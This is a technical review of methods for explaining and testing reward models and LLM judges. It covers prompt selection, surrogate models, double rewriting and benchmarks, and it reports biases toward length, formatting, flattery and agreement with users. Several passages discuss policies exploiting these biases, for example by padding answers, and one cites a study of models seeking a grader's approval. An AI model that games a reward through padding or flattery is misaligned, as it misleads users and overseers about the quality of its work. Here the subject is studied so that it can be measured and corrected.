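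*When word order matters* separated two things that usually go together, as the image of a cat with elephant skin does. Sentences with similar meanings usually share words, so the researchers built sentences that shared most of their words but differed in who did what to whom. On these sentences, transformers matched people's brain activity less well than models that represent syntax explicitly. A reviewer pointed out that the remaining differences in wording could have affected the result.

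### Choosing prompts for chatbots

Chatbots write answers instead of ranking sentences, so researchers who want to compare them have to choose prompts. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, adapted MAD competition to this task, and Luo and colleagues later applied the same idea to reward models. For two language models f₁ and f₂, the method selects the prompt x with the lowest value of

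M(f₁(x), f₂(x)) + λ M(x, I).

M measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and I is the set of prompts already selected. The first term favours prompts that the two models answer differently. The second, weighted by λ, is a diversity term that penalises prompts similar to those in I. The method selects the prompt with the lowest total. Suppose λ is 1 and I already contains poetry prompts. A new poetry prompt with an answer similarity of 0.60 and a similarity to the set of 0.95 gets a total of 1.55. A recipe prompt with values of 0.70 and 0.75 gets 1.45, so the method selects it even though the two models' answers to it are more alike. In one selection made without the diversity term, four of the ten writing prompts involved poetry, but with the term added, almost every prompt involved a different task.

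Feng and colleagues compared eight models on science, mathematics, writing and coding. They started with 30,000 prompts in each area and selected ten for each of the 28 pairs of models, giving 280 comparisons per area. Thirteen postgraduates chose the better answer or declared a tie. A tie can mean that both answers are good in different ways or that both fail in different ways, and neither kind of tie helps much in deciding which model is better. Feng and colleagues ranked the models with Elo, a rating system from chess, which counts both kinds as half a win for each model.

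GPT-4-Turbo came first overall and Vicuna-13B last, but newer models have since overtaken all eight, so the comparison of selection methods is now more useful than the ranking. For seven of the models, Feng and colleagues compared the mathematics ranking with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MAD selection reproduced the accuracy order except that it swapped the last two models, a rank correlation of 0.96. Random prompts gave a correlation of 0.79, and two rules based on the models' token probabilities gave 0.82 and 0.68. With only seven models, a different random sample could easily have done better or worse, so this is only moderate evidence for the method.

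The selection rule also has a weakness, because answers can differ in meaning without differing in quality. Most of the writing prompts it selected were open-ended, such as requests for a short story, and two good answers to such a prompt will nearly always differ. Raters tended to prefer longer, more detailed answers to these prompts. GPT-4-Turbo, which ranked first in writing, averaged 455 words, while ChatGLM3-6B, which ranked last, averaged 221. The ranking can't show how much of GPT-4-Turbo's lead came from better writing and how much from length.

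*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference. A language model predicts these preferences from the prompts and earlier comparisons, so the models under test don't have to answer the whole pool first. People still make the judgments. In experiments on several datasets, the method ranked models using about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget. The reduction depends on the task and the method. In translation and summarisation, the selection method in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, 2025) still needed about 70% of the test data to get the same result as with all of it.

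Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also correct for the fact that the selected prompts aren't typical. Suppose two prompts are equally common in ordinary use, and people prefer model B's answer 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. B's true win rate is 75%. If the method picks the first prompt 80% of the time because it is more informative, B will win 84% of the comparisons. To correct this, the researchers divide each prompt's ordinary frequency by the frequency with which the method picks it, and use the result as a weight. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the weighted win rate is

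0.8 × 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

Poor predictions make the method slower, but the chance that it names the worse model stays below a limit set in advance.

A researcher who wants to know whether a reward model ever prefers a padded answer to a complete one can use controversial pairs without weighting them. To estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, the researcher must weight each pair by how likely it is to occur there. A synthetic pair that would almost never occur then gets a weight close to zero, however clearly it separates the two hypotheses.

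## Testing rival explanations of one reward model

When a reward model is the adjudicator, the candidates are explanations of that model, and each one has to predict its margins. Researchers have developed the parts of such a test separately, often for other purposes. The parts fit together like this:

1. Propose features of a response that might affect the score.
2. Turn each hypothesis into a surrogate that predicts margins from those features.
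3. Fit every surrogate to the reward model's margins on ordinary pairs of responses.
4. Search for fluent pairs on which the fitted surrogates disagree.
5. Run the reward model on those pairs and compare its margins with the predictions.
6. Repeat the comparison on fresh pairs that played no part in the earlier steps.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did much of this on a leading open reward model. A language model proposed features, the researchers measured how the score changed when other language models added or removed each one, and they checked the features that passed on new data. But they tested each feature separately and did not search for pairs of responses on which two explanations predicted different margins.

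Testing features separately can mislead, because an edit that adds one feature often adds another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) illustrates six superficial features that a reward model might favour by rewriting the six-word answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The versions that add padding, repeat the user's context, broaden the scope or give a confidence range have between 18 and 24 words. If a reward model scored all four above the original, the results would support a preference for each feature, but a preference for length would also explain them all. Comparing the version that repeats the context (18 words) with the one that gives a confidence range (20 words) would be more informative. The length hypothesis predicts almost no margin between them, while the repeated-context and confidence-range hypotheses predict margins of opposite sign.

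### Where candidate features come from

Many candidate explanations are human guesses. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, assertiveness and verbosity, drawn partly from earlier research and partly from language models' suggestions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, recorded 84 features of each response, such as its emotional tone, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They used these features and information about the users and conversations to predict how reliably reward models would correctly rank a pair they hadn't been trained on. The predictions explained 52% of the variation on one dataset and 38% on another. Part of the unexplained variation is noise, because they could hold out each pair only five times.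 Still, a long list of sensible features evidently doesn't guarantee a good surrogate.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of features and describes each vector from a larger network as a combination of a few of them. It can find features that nobody has named in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained one for each of seven preference datasets, using the difference between the two responses' embeddings (vectors that summarise their meaning). Each autoencoder learned 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong. The researchers kept the description only if a second language model could use it to judge, significantly better than chance, which response in other pairs had more of the feature.

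Movva and colleagues used features to explain human labels, predicting them with an average AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.766 for a reward model. A researcher could explain a reward model instead by fitting the same features to its margins. Either fit would show only that the features correlate with the labels or margins, a limit Movva and colleagues acknowledge for their own results.

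The features also depend on how developers collected the responses. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, had the same instructions. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and its features mostly concerned style, tone and refusals. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately diverse answers to each prompt, and the features mostly concerned topics and values. A feature that hardly varies between responses won't appear in the results, even if the reward model would respond strongly to it.

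Other researchers have had mixed results with sparse autoencoders. Verhoeven and colleagues adapted Movva's method to look for features that distinguish pairs a reward model ranks correctly only after training on them from pairs it ranks correctly without that training. They found clear differences on PRISM but had much more difficulty on Community Alignment, probably because a single model wrote all the responses. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that their method missed some of the features that affected the reward. Wang and colleagues found sparse autoencoders less useful than proposals from a language model. None of these results is a clear failure to replicate, since the data, networks and aims differed. Still, anyone relying on such features should retrain the autoencoder from a different random seed and check that the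 same features appear.

Larger autoencoders can have far too many features to interpret by hand. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had features numbered past 60,000, so they used GPT-4o to write each feature's description from texts that activated it.

Language models can also propose features directly. Wang and colleagues gave one a set of scored responses and asked what the higher-scoring ones had in common. They didn't mention that they were looking for biases, since the model might then have listed biases it had read about. Another language model then suggested variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeated. In one case, a typo in a response led to a proposal about spelling errors, then repeated words, then extra spaces between words. The reward model turned out to favour extra spaces, which few people would have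 guessed.

Such proposals still depend heavily on the language model's prior knowledge. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) describes a test on data about living things, altered so that some real-world patterns no longer held. The language model kept proposing hypotheses based on this knowledge, and most failed on held-out data. The hypotheses that passed matched the altered patterns.

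Plausible explanations of reward models often fail too. He and colleagues asked language models why a reward model preferred one response to another. They added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, GPT-4o's proposals changed both scores in the expected direction 35.57% of the time. The best explainer, which they had trained on the reward model's reactions to earlier rewrites, reached 48.44%. Poor rewrites may have caused some of the failures. But if any change in the right direction counts as a success, a feature with no real effect could pass both tests by luck about a quarter of the time.

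### From features to predicted margins

The simplest surrogate gives each feature a fixed weight. Write f_j(a) for the amount of feature j in response a, and w_j for its weight. The predicted margin between responses a and b is

m(a, b) = Σ w_j [f_j(a) − f_j(b)].

A pure length hypothesis has one term, and a mixed hypothesis has several. Neither includes a constant, because swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the margin.

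Some features are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and paragraphing by counting line breaks. Completeness is harder to measure because a person or a language model has to decide what counts as a correct point, and will sometimes get it wrong. Random mistakes make the estimated weight of completeness too small. If length and completeness are correlated, some of the missing effect then appears as an effect of length, so the comparison is biased towards whichever feature is easier to measure. One remedy is to write test answers with a known number of correct points.

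Fitting each surrogate separately lets each hypothesis match ordinary pairs as well as it can. The weight in a one-feature surrogate then also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies that feature. This doesn't hurt prediction as long as the features keep occurring together, but the search looks for pairs in which they don't.

### What to search for

Suppose two fitted surrogates predict margins of m_A and m_B for a pair q, with typical errors s_A and s_B. A suitable disagreement score is

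D(q) = |m_A(q) − m_B(q)| / √(s_A² + s_B²).

The two predictions can have the same sign, because the reward model returns a number. With more than two surrogates, a researcher can compare them two at a time or use the expected information gain.

Disagreement alone would lead the search to gibberish or to many versions of one pair. To avoid this, let a and b be the responses in q to the prompt x, and let S be the set of pairs already chosen. The next pair is the one that maximises

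D(q) − λ · max sim(q, q′), with the maximum taken over q′ in S,

subject to log p(a | x) ≥ τ and log p(b | x) ≥ τ.

Here p is a response's probability under a language model, τ is the lowest log probability allowed, sim measures how similar two pairs are, and λ sets the weight on diversity. The threshold τ has to depend on the response's length. At an average log probability of −2 per word, a 100-word answer gets −200 and an equally fluent 300-word answer gets −600, so a single threshold would exclude fluent long answers or admit disfluent short ones.

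Golan and colleagues used a similar constraint in their search for controversial sentences, but one of the competing models supplied the probability, so a sentence could pass because of that model's own errors. They suggested using a separate, strong language model to keep the search within one kind of text, for example when looking for film reviews on which two sentiment classifiers disagree. They warned that this is harder than it seems, since people rejected many sentences that their best model accepted. Language models have improved greatly since then, but it's still worth reading a sample of the pairs.

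The pairs should vary in how a feature changes as well as in topic. For example, to separate length from repetition, some answers should be long because they add examples, and others because they add caveats or background. Where possible, the search should also keep other known features, such as formatting and tone, equal within each pair.

The search uses only the surrogates' predictions, so nobody sees the reward model's margins until the pairs are fixed. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) instead uses the reward model to steer the search towards responses it scores incorrectly. That is a sensible way to find errors, but it would bias a comparison between explanations, because the choice of pairs would depend partly on their outcomes.

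### Four ways to find the pairs

When the hypotheses name specific features, it's easy to describe the ideal pair, such as the padded and terse answers that test length against completeness. It's harder to find or write natural text that fits the description.

Gradient search is the least suitable method here. Golan and colleagues needed their objective, models and face-drawing software to be differentiable, so they had to write a differentiable approximation of the original software. Neither a word count nor another language model's count of correct points has a useful gradient. Gradient search is more practical for a surrogate built on embeddings, but it produces a vector that the researcher still has to turn into words.

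Word replacement needs no gradients, but the number of options grows quickly with length. With the 29,157-word vocabulary that Golan and colleagues used, there are about 233,000 single replacements in an eight-word sentence and 5.8 million in a 200-word answer. They used the models' predictions for individual words to estimate which replacements were worth testing in full. The method suits hypotheses about wording, such as a preference for "should" over "may", but it can't easily add a correct point or 200 words of padding.

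Rewriting by a language model can do both. The main problem is that the rewriter changes other things too. Jiang and colleagues reduced this by first having GPT-4o identify the words relevant to an attribute, then asking it to concentrate its edits around them. A similar method by He and colleagues discarded any feature that was equally present in both original responses. Wang and colleagues used rewriters from three companies, since an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models can indeed be biased towards the styles of particular language models.

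Reber and colleagues correct for unwanted changes by rewriting twice. In their experiment with typos, one review began with a vowel and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

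This works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental changes in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature under test. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a rewriter may drop correct points when it shortens an answer and add some when it lengthens one.

Selecting pairs from a pool avoids rewriting. If length and completeness conflict in 3% of pairs, a pool of 100,000 contains about 3,000 useful ones. However, someone first has to measure length and completeness across the whole pool, and two independently written answers usually differ in many other ways. Selected and rewritten pairs have different weaknesses, so agreement between their results is better evidence than more pairs of either kind.

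### Length against completeness

Suppose ordinary answers contain about one correct point per 100 words. A researcher fits two surrogates to a reward model's margins. One gives a margin of 1 for every 100 extra words, and the other gives 1 for every extra correct point. The search then finds response A, which has 200 more words than response B but 3 fewer correct points. The researcher also tests two answers that differ by 200 words but make the same number of correct points.

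| Pair | Length surrogate | Completeness surrogate | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 more words, 3 fewer correct points | +2 | −3 | −1.1 |
| 200 more words, equally many correct points | +2 | 0 | +0.5 |

The completeness surrogate comes closer on both pairs. If both surrogates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the two results together favour completeness by about 55 to 1.

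Yet the reward model also gave the longer answer a higher score when the number of correct points was equal, which a model that tracked only completeness would not do. To estimate both effects, let w_L be the weight per 100 words and w_P the weight per correct point. The second pair gives

2w_L = 0.5, so w_L = 0.25.

Substituting this into the equation for the first pair gives

2(0.25) − 3w_P = −1.1, so w_P = 1.6/3 ≈ 0.53.

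By these estimates, the reward model tracks both features, and 213 words of padding raise the score as much as one correct point. That would matter to a developer, because adding 213 words may be easier for a policy than getting another point right. Both pure hypotheses are wrong, although the 55 to 1 result is correct as a comparison between them.

The weights also provide a check on the original fits. In ordinary answers, 100 extra words come with one extra correct point, so together they should add 0.25 + 0.53 = 0.78 to the score, but both surrogates predicted an increase of 1. The missing 0.22 may come from another feature that usually accompanies longer, more complete answers, such as clearer organisation, or from an interaction between length and completeness.

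### Estimating weights and interactions

Two pairs are too few to estimate the weights reliably, because two equations with two unknowns usually have an exact solution even if the surrogate is wrong. Individual margins also include idiosyncratic errors. *Discretizing Reward Models* proves that a reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still give different scores to equally good answers. Suppose each step in quality adds s to the score, and each answer's score also includes an error distributed uniformly between −s/2 and s/2. The ranking is then always right, but the scores differ by more than s/2 in a quarter of all pairs of equally good answers. A single margin of +0.5 is therefore weak evidence that length matters. An average of +0.5 over 100 varied pairs would be much stronger evidence, because if the margins had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error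 of the average would be only 0.1.

The pairs that best distinguish the hypotheses are not enough to estimate the weights. If every pair sets 200 extra words against 3 missing points, the margins determine only the value of 2w_L − 3w_P. Weights of 0.25 and 0.53 give about −1.1, but so do 0 and 0.37, or 0.5 and 0.7. The search has replaced a strong positive correlation between length and completeness with an equally strong negative one. At a correlation of 0.95, positive or negative, the standard errors of the weights are about 3.2 times as large as with no correlation. The test set therefore also needs pairs that differ only in length and pairs that differ only in completeness.

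Fixed weights can also be wrong, since the value of extra words may depend on what else the answer contains. Suppose the answers in the example had either 100 or 300 words and either one or four correct points. These scores, measured from the short answer with one point, would produce the same two margins as before:

| | 1 correct point | 4 correct points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0.8 |
| 300 words | −0.3 | 1.3 |

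The 300-word answer with one correct point scores 1.1 below the 100-word answer with four. Of the two answers with four correct points, the longer one scores 0.5 higher. Of the two with one correct point, the longer one scores 0.3 lower, although the fixed weights predict 0.5 higher. This reward model therefore scores longer answers higher only when they contain enough correct points. Each correct point adds 0.53 to the score of a long answer and 0.27 to that of a short one.

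To represent this, a surrogate needs an interaction term, such as length multiplied by the number of correct points, and the test needs all four combinations. Including every interaction is impractical, since ten features have 45 two-way interactions and the 84 features that Verhoeven and colleagues recorded have 3,486. A reasonable compromise is to start with the features that have the largest weights and add an interaction when the errors show a pattern, such as when the surrogate consistently overrates long answers with few correct points.

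### Confirmation on fresh pairs

By this stage, a researcher has tried many features and surrogates, and some will fit the data by luck. Wang and colleagues looked for features that the reward model favoured and a strong judge disfavoured. They tested their candidates on a validation set with a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Seventeen passed, but on new prompts only 10 of those were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

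Fresh pairs should also test the predictions on which the winning surrogate differs from its rivals. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) does this for theories of how people choose between options, which an automated system proposed and compared. The researchers preregistered their predictions and analysis code for the winning theory, then tested people on new choices designed so that it and each alternative predicted opposite answers. They also tested the theory's specific prediction that an advantage counts for more when the values are low. A similar test of the reward model in the example would use new prompts and a new rewriter, and would check a prediction such as the 0.3 penalty for padding an answer with one correct point.

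It also helps to run the whole procedure on a reward model with a known preference. A researcher can create one by adding, say, 0.5 to the score for every 100 words, then check that the estimated weight for length rises by 0.5. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test of the first step alone, adding a bonus for openings such as "Sure", for headings or for lists, and checking whether the language model proposed the right feature. It did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal among the responses, but the estimates are rough because each condition had only ten runs.

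A test that detects planted preferences may still fail to give useful results on real ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test of whose approval a language model seeks. The test correctly identified the target when researchers used a prompt to make the model favour a grader, the user or the developer's leadership. It could not rank the unmodified models, probably because they responded differently to the conflict in the test.

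### Differences for judges

A judge that compares two responses gives a verdict instead of two scores, so there is no margin to read off. The log odds of its verdicts can take the margin's place. Suppose its preference for response A has strength m, and it also has a tendency o to choose whichever response comes first. A simple model is

log odds of choosing A = m + o when A comes first, and m − o when A comes second.

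If the judge chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the log odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum gives the preference for A's content, m = 0.90, and half their difference gives the effect of order, o = 1.30, so order matters more than content in this example. Averaging the percentages instead gives 65%, or log odds of 0.62, which understates the preference for A. With 100 verdicts in each order, the standard error of m is about 0.2.

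A researcher can replace m with a surrogate in the same equation and then estimate the weights for length, completeness and order together from single verdicts on many pairs. An interaction term can test whether the tendency to choose the first response varies, for example by being stronger when both responses are long.

Setting the judge to return only its most probable verdict removes sampling noise but hides the strength of the preference, since a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same answer. Some services report the probability of each verdict, which gives the log odds from one run in each order. These probabilities are less helpful if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the verdict is often nearly certain by the end of the reasoning. Most of the variation is then between runs, so measuring it requires repeated runs or more pairs.

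A judge may also prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. No surrogate that gives each response its own score can reproduce such a cycle, so it's worth checking some sets of three responses for cycles before fitting the surrogate.

Many judges are available only as a service, without access to their gradients or internal vectors. The search for pairs still works, because it uses only the surrogates, and a researcher can still train a sparse autoencoder on another model's embeddings. Judges can also explain their verdicts, an advantage when forming hypotheses. *BiasScope* (2026) alters the responses in a dataset, collects the judge's explanations of its mistakes, and has another language model extract possible biases from them for testing. These explanations often omit what influenced the verdict, so they can suggest features to test but can't rule any out.

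## What edited and contrasted responses have shown

Most evidence about what real reward models track comes from experiments simpler than a search with fitted surrogates. Researchers edit a response so that one feature changes, or they build a pair of responses whose ranking depends on which of two features the model rewards. The cat with elephant skin separated shape from texture in the same way. Many reward models and judges respond to length, confidence, jargon or agreement with the user, but the strength and even the direction of the effect differ between models.

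### Why rewrite a response twice

The experiment with typos showed that a rewriter's accidental tidying can distort the estimated effect of a feature. The size of the distortion depends on which responses are in the sample. Suppose a feature is worth exactly 1 point, and the rewriter also fixes small errors on its first pass over a response, which adds 0.5 points, but finds nothing more to fix on its second pass.

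| Original response | Original score | After one rewrite | After a second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the feature | 2.0 | 3.5 (feature added) | 2.5 (feature removed) |
| Has the feature | 3.0 | 2.5 (feature removed) | 3.5 (feature added) |

Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an effect of 1.5 in the top row and 0.5 in the bottom row, when the correct effect is 1 in both. These errors cancel only if the sample contains as many responses with the feature as without it and the tidying helps both kinds equally. If 80% of the responses lack the feature, the estimate is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. The double-rewriting method that Reber and colleagues introduced compares the two rewritten versions instead, which gives 1 in both rows.

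They also tested the method on a sentiment classifier, which they treated as a reward model because length should hardly affect whether a film review counts as positive. They sampled reviews to create an increasingly strong correlation between length and positive sentiment. Comparing average scores produced a false effect of length that grew with the correlation. The single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

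The correction also changes results for real models. Researchers at NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several biases of an earlier one, including a preference for length. Double rewriting showed a smaller reduction in that preference than average scores did, and suggested that the new model might have started to penalise complexity.

### Edits that reverse a preference

Jiang and colleagues used edits to explain a reward model's individual choices. For each pair of responses, they had GPT-4o make the preferred response worse and the rejected one better on each of 15 attributes. They call an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the model's choice and a semifactual if it doesn't. For three small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, they found reversing edits for both responses in 69% of comparisons about harmlessness. When GPT-4o made 15 edits without a specified attribute, the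 figure was 22%. For HelpSteer2, a dataset with much longer responses, the figures were 33% with specified attributes and 4% without.

Such edits can distinguish models that make the same choice. In one comparison, two models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number. The older model's choice reversed when the response became less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive. Of the edits with the largest effects on the newer model, only those for sensitivity and informativeness reversed its choice, so Jiang and colleagues concluded that its preference had a more trustworthy basis. They chose this single example because it fitted the models' overall patterns. In another example, the newer model correctly preferred a refusal to help with betting on dog fights, but it scored the refusal even higher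 after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user.

They also measured how often edits to each attribute reversed a model's choices. This rate depends on the original margins, since an edit that lowers a response's score by 1 point reverses a margin of 0.5 but not a margin of 2. One model had higher reversal rates for every attribute on HelpSteer2, possibly only because its original margins were small.

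The newer model, unlike the older one, had trained on harmlessness data, and its choices were most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by another method, apparently with the same two models. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 160,800 preference pairs, for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are target features, which the training should teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, are spoiler features, which the model might learn by accident. The researchers then modelled each model's scores as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant for each prompt. The weight for harmlessness was −0.85 in the older model and 2.09 in the newer one, which had trained on these pairs. The weight for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

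These weights describe correlations in unedited responses, so they may include the effects of unlisted features. Their agreement with the edits makes the result more credible than either study would alone.

Even after training, the newer model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. Some of these may be labelling errors. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked incorrectly. Or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may share a bias. When Revel and colleagues rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model became more likely to disagree with the human labels.

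### When people share the preference

A model's preference for a feature is a fault only if people don't share it, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed the same edited pairs to models and people. They increased one of five features at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness) and used double rewriting to produce the comparison response. Four reward models and three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

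The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists about as much, so the high rate doesn't show a bias relative to people. Reward models differed most from people on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, but they also favoured flattery, choosing the version that agreed excessively with the user about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose that version about as often as people did.

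The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. Some of that could be noise in the human votes. If 60% of people preferred one response in every pair, a majority vote of three people would pick the less popular response 35% of the time, so a model that always chose the more popular one would appear wrong on 35% of pairs. Models and people also differed in how often they chose the edited version, by an average of 20.5 percentage points. This difference is better evidence of bias, because random disagreement between raters partly averages out.

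The biases may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people had preferred the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features added. The average difference between the models and people fell to 10 points, but disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models had not been overvaluing.

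The edits could also change more than the intended attribute. In the paper's example of a length edit, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that mentions "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels, which makes it more technical as well as longer. Double rewriting wouldn't correct this, because shortening the sentence again would probably remove the technical terms too.

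### Style against correctness

The most direct conflicts pair a correct response with an incorrect one written in a more appealing style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes such pairs for chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three, both responses have the same style; in three, the correct one has the more elaborate style; and in three, the incorrect one does.

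Their example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. One reward model gave these scores:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: names superposition | 4.48 |
| Incorrect: the same sentence, but names entanglement | 4.47 |
| Incorrect: names entanglement and adds a closing phrase | 4.66 |

Correcting the error raised the score by 0.01 points, while the closing phrase raised it by 0.19. This model would have passed a test that used only the first two responses.

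When the incorrect response had the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of 2024 chose the correct one only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models averaged 52.5% on these hard comparisons and ranged from 44.6% to 60.0%. On real conversations in which people had chosen the shorter or plainer answer, they averaged 32.8%.

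The lower figure is harder to interpret. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 65% of all pairs, and a model always prefers the longer answer. Its accuracy is 65% overall but zero on the pairs where people chose the shorter answer. Selecting pairs by the human choice therefore makes even a sensible use of length look bad. RM-Bench avoids this problem because which response is correct doesn't depend on style.

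The bias also affected language models trained on the scores. Training with one of these reward models increased Qwen3-4B's average response from 274 to 331 words. When the researchers first adjusted the reward model to depend less on such features, the average was 285 words, and another language model rated the responses slightly better. The adjustment also shortened a second policy's responses without changing their quality.

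Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. Using school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with two correct ones, of about 171 and 477 words. An older model, DeBERTa, chose the correct solution much more often when it was long. Several recent models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the correct solution less often when it was long. A test that looked only for a preference for long answers would have missed this bias.

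Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before only the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without the phrase than with it. No rewriter was involved and the answers themselves were unchanged, so these pairs isolate the effect of the phrase unusually well.

In a third test, the user's message suggested an answer. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion.

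| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The first column may overstate how much the models favour agreement. DeBERTa had answered all of its questions correctly, yet it chose the right answer only 60.2% of the time after the user suggested it. Agreement can't explain this drop, so some of DeBERTa's errors after wrong suggestions may also come from instability when the prompt changes. This explanation fits AllenAI-Llama-8B less well, since correct suggestions hardly affected it. A message that suggests no answer would be a useful control.

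Fein and colleagues also found the average difference between the models' internal vectors for hedged and direct answers, then removed that component from every vector before the models computed their scores. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and similar changes reduced the effects of length and of an answer's position in a list. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of its original 70.1%. This is stronger evidence than decoding a feature, because removing the information changed the score. The method failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

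Style can also conflict with a user's values. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested six models, including judges, on pairs of responses in which one matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. The models had a profile describing both, and they favoured style over values by 32.83%. The profiles contained about 200 statements about values and only four about style, but the preference for style remained in a further test of whether this imbalance explained the result.

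### What a labelled component measures

Some reward models seem to need no such experiments, because they report separate scores for different qualities. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced one of these, ArmoRM. It has 19 components with labels such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, each trained to predict ratings of that quality. The final score is

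R = Σ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity),

where rᵢ is the score from component i, gᵢ(x) is its weight for the prompt x, and λᵢ sets a penalty for verbosity.

An informal independent audit checked how often each component gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. Only one component passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, but 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2. The real contrast is smaller, because the audit applied its standard inconsistently. It required 65% accuracy on HH-RLHF, but on HelpSteer2 it passed a component with 57.8%. At least three more components had accuracies between 56% and 62% on HH-RLHF, clearly above chance for 800 pairs.

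Some of the audit's labels, including "engagement" and "depth", are also missing from Wang and colleagues' published list of components, so it is unclear which components those results describe. The five labels below do appear in the list. The last column uses only pairs whose human ratings differed by at least two points on the named quality and by at most one on the others.

| Component | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, all qualities | HelpSteer2, mainly this quality |
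|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

Agreement with overall preferences is a poor test of any single component, so the low figures for HH-RLHF don't show that the components fail to measure what they are labeled as measuring. An accuracy of 39% for verbosity means that people preferred the response with the lower verbosity score 61% of the time, as we would expect from an accurate measure if people disliked padding. Similarly, some of these raters were choosing the less harmful response, which may often have been the less helpful one.

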